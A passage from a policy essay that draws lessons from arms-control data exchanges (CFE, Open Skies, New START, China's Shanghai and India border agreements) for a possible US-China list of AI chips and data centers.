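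| Vienna Document | Doubts about exercises | Thresholds easy to stay under | Ended Russian data |
| Open Skies Treaty | No list, but disputed flight limits | Minor | Ended American and Russian participation |

Political rupture was the deciding factor in the breakdowns, and no agreement ended because inspectors had caught a state with a false list. The worst dispute over a list, in 1990, was settled in seven months, even as the Soviet Union was falling apart, because both presidents wanted the treaty. New START is the clearest example of a political breakdown ending verification. Its rules were recent and Russia had apparently kept to its limits, but the verification system still collapsed when political relations broke down.

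When the United States left Open Skies, it cited Russia's violation of the treaty's rules over Kaliningrad. Germany, France and other allies agreed that Russia was breaking the rules, but they stayed because they valued the treaty more.

Outdated rules best explain the breakdown in the case of the CFE Treaty, because Russia had a real grievance about limits designed for the Warsaw Pact, which no longer existed. If the adapted treaty had taken effect, Russia would have had one less reason to suspend its participation in 2007. But negotiators did write new rules, and both sides accepted them on paper. The rules never took effect because NATO members tied ratification to the withdrawal of Russian troops from Georgia and Moldova. Better flank limits also probably wouldn't have kept inspectors in Russia after 2022.

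As with the nuclear inspections, this record leaves out undetected cheating. Smaller violations also gave a treaty's opponents something to cite when they wanted to leave it, as the American government cited Kaliningrad.

### China's own lists

China belonged to none of the five agreements, but it has exchanged military data with its neighbors for decades. In April 1996 it signed an agreement in Shanghai with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan that covered the land within 100 kilometers of their shared borders. The signatories agreed to exchange information about their forces there, give notice of large exercises and invite observers to some of them.

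A second agreement, signed in Moscow a year later, allowed China to keep up to 130,400 troops in its part of the zone and the other four states together to keep the same number on their side. It also capped major weapons and provided for yearly data and mutual inspections. The parties set it to run until the end of 2020, with five-year extensions. Inspection teams have regularly visited border units, but the governments publish neither the data nor the results, so outsiders cannot tell how accurate the lists are.

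China signed a similar agreement with India in November 1996. The two states promised to limit tanks, large guns and other weapons near their disputed border, exchange data on them, and avoid exercises there with more than about 15,000 troops. Full implementation depended on the two states agreeing where the line between them ran. They exchanged maps of only its least disputed section, and the limits and data exchange never took effect. In June 2020 a fight in the Galwan Valley killed 20 Indian and at least four Chinese soldiers.

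The two agreements date from the same year and used similar tools, but China and its former Soviet neighbors were settling their borders and improving relations, while China and India could not agree on a map. This supports the lesson from Europe that such lists depend on politics. It also shows that China will accept foreign inspectors, at least when the limits are equal, the data stay secret and the inspections cover only a strip of territory.

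China has also admitted international inspectors to sites deeper inside the country. It has accepted several hundred inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, many of them at industrial plants, and in 2002 it became the first of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states to bring an Additional Protocol with the IAEA into force. But China stopped reporting to the United Nations register of arms transfers in the late 1990s because the United States had listed its own arms sales to Taiwan there, and did not resume until 2007.

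Chinese officials have long argued that openness about intentions matters more than openness about numbers, and that weaker states cannot safely reveal as much as stronger ones. Beijing rejects three-way talks on nuclear reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia, The Korea Times reports. In 2020 its chief arms control official said China would gladly join if the United States came down to the Chinese level. At the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, Xi proposed eventually eliminating nuclear weapons, according to Blinova (2026), in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik. That goal is far more ambitious than a data exchange, but it does not commit China to any action soon.

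### What would a list between the United States and China face?

China could make the same argument about AI chips, since the United States has many more of them. A list without limits would not require China to accept a fixed ratio. But it would show how far behind China was, and Beijing might prefer to keep Washington uncertain about that. The 1997 border agreement avoided this problem by setting equal ceilings, which the United States would be unlikely to accept for AI chips while it is ahead.

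American export controls create a difficulty that the military treaties never had. A correct Chinese entry might list Nvidia chips that had reached the country illegally, and their serial numbers could help American investigators find China's suppliers. China would therefore have a strong reason to leave those chips off the list, even if it did not want to deceive anyone about its total computing capacity. Unless the United States agreed not to use the list to enforce the controls, false entries could be a larger problem than they were in Europe.

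The most likely cause of a breakdown is still a dispute over another issue, probably Taiwan. China cut off several military talks with the United States in August 2022 after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited the island. In July 2024 it suspended talks on arms control and nonproliferation over American arms sales to Taiwan. The United States could also break off cooperation, as it did when it left the Open Skies Treaty, and a new president could reverse a predecessor's promise.

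A suspended data center list would also lose its value faster than a missile list. Russia's silos did not move after its last New START data exchange in September 2022, and missile forces change slowly, so the old figures were useful for years. A data center that grows by 10 percent a month doubles in just over seven months. The suspension that ended New START's data exchanges lasted almost three years. After one that long, the United States and China would still know where the older campuses were but would have to re-estimate what was inside them.
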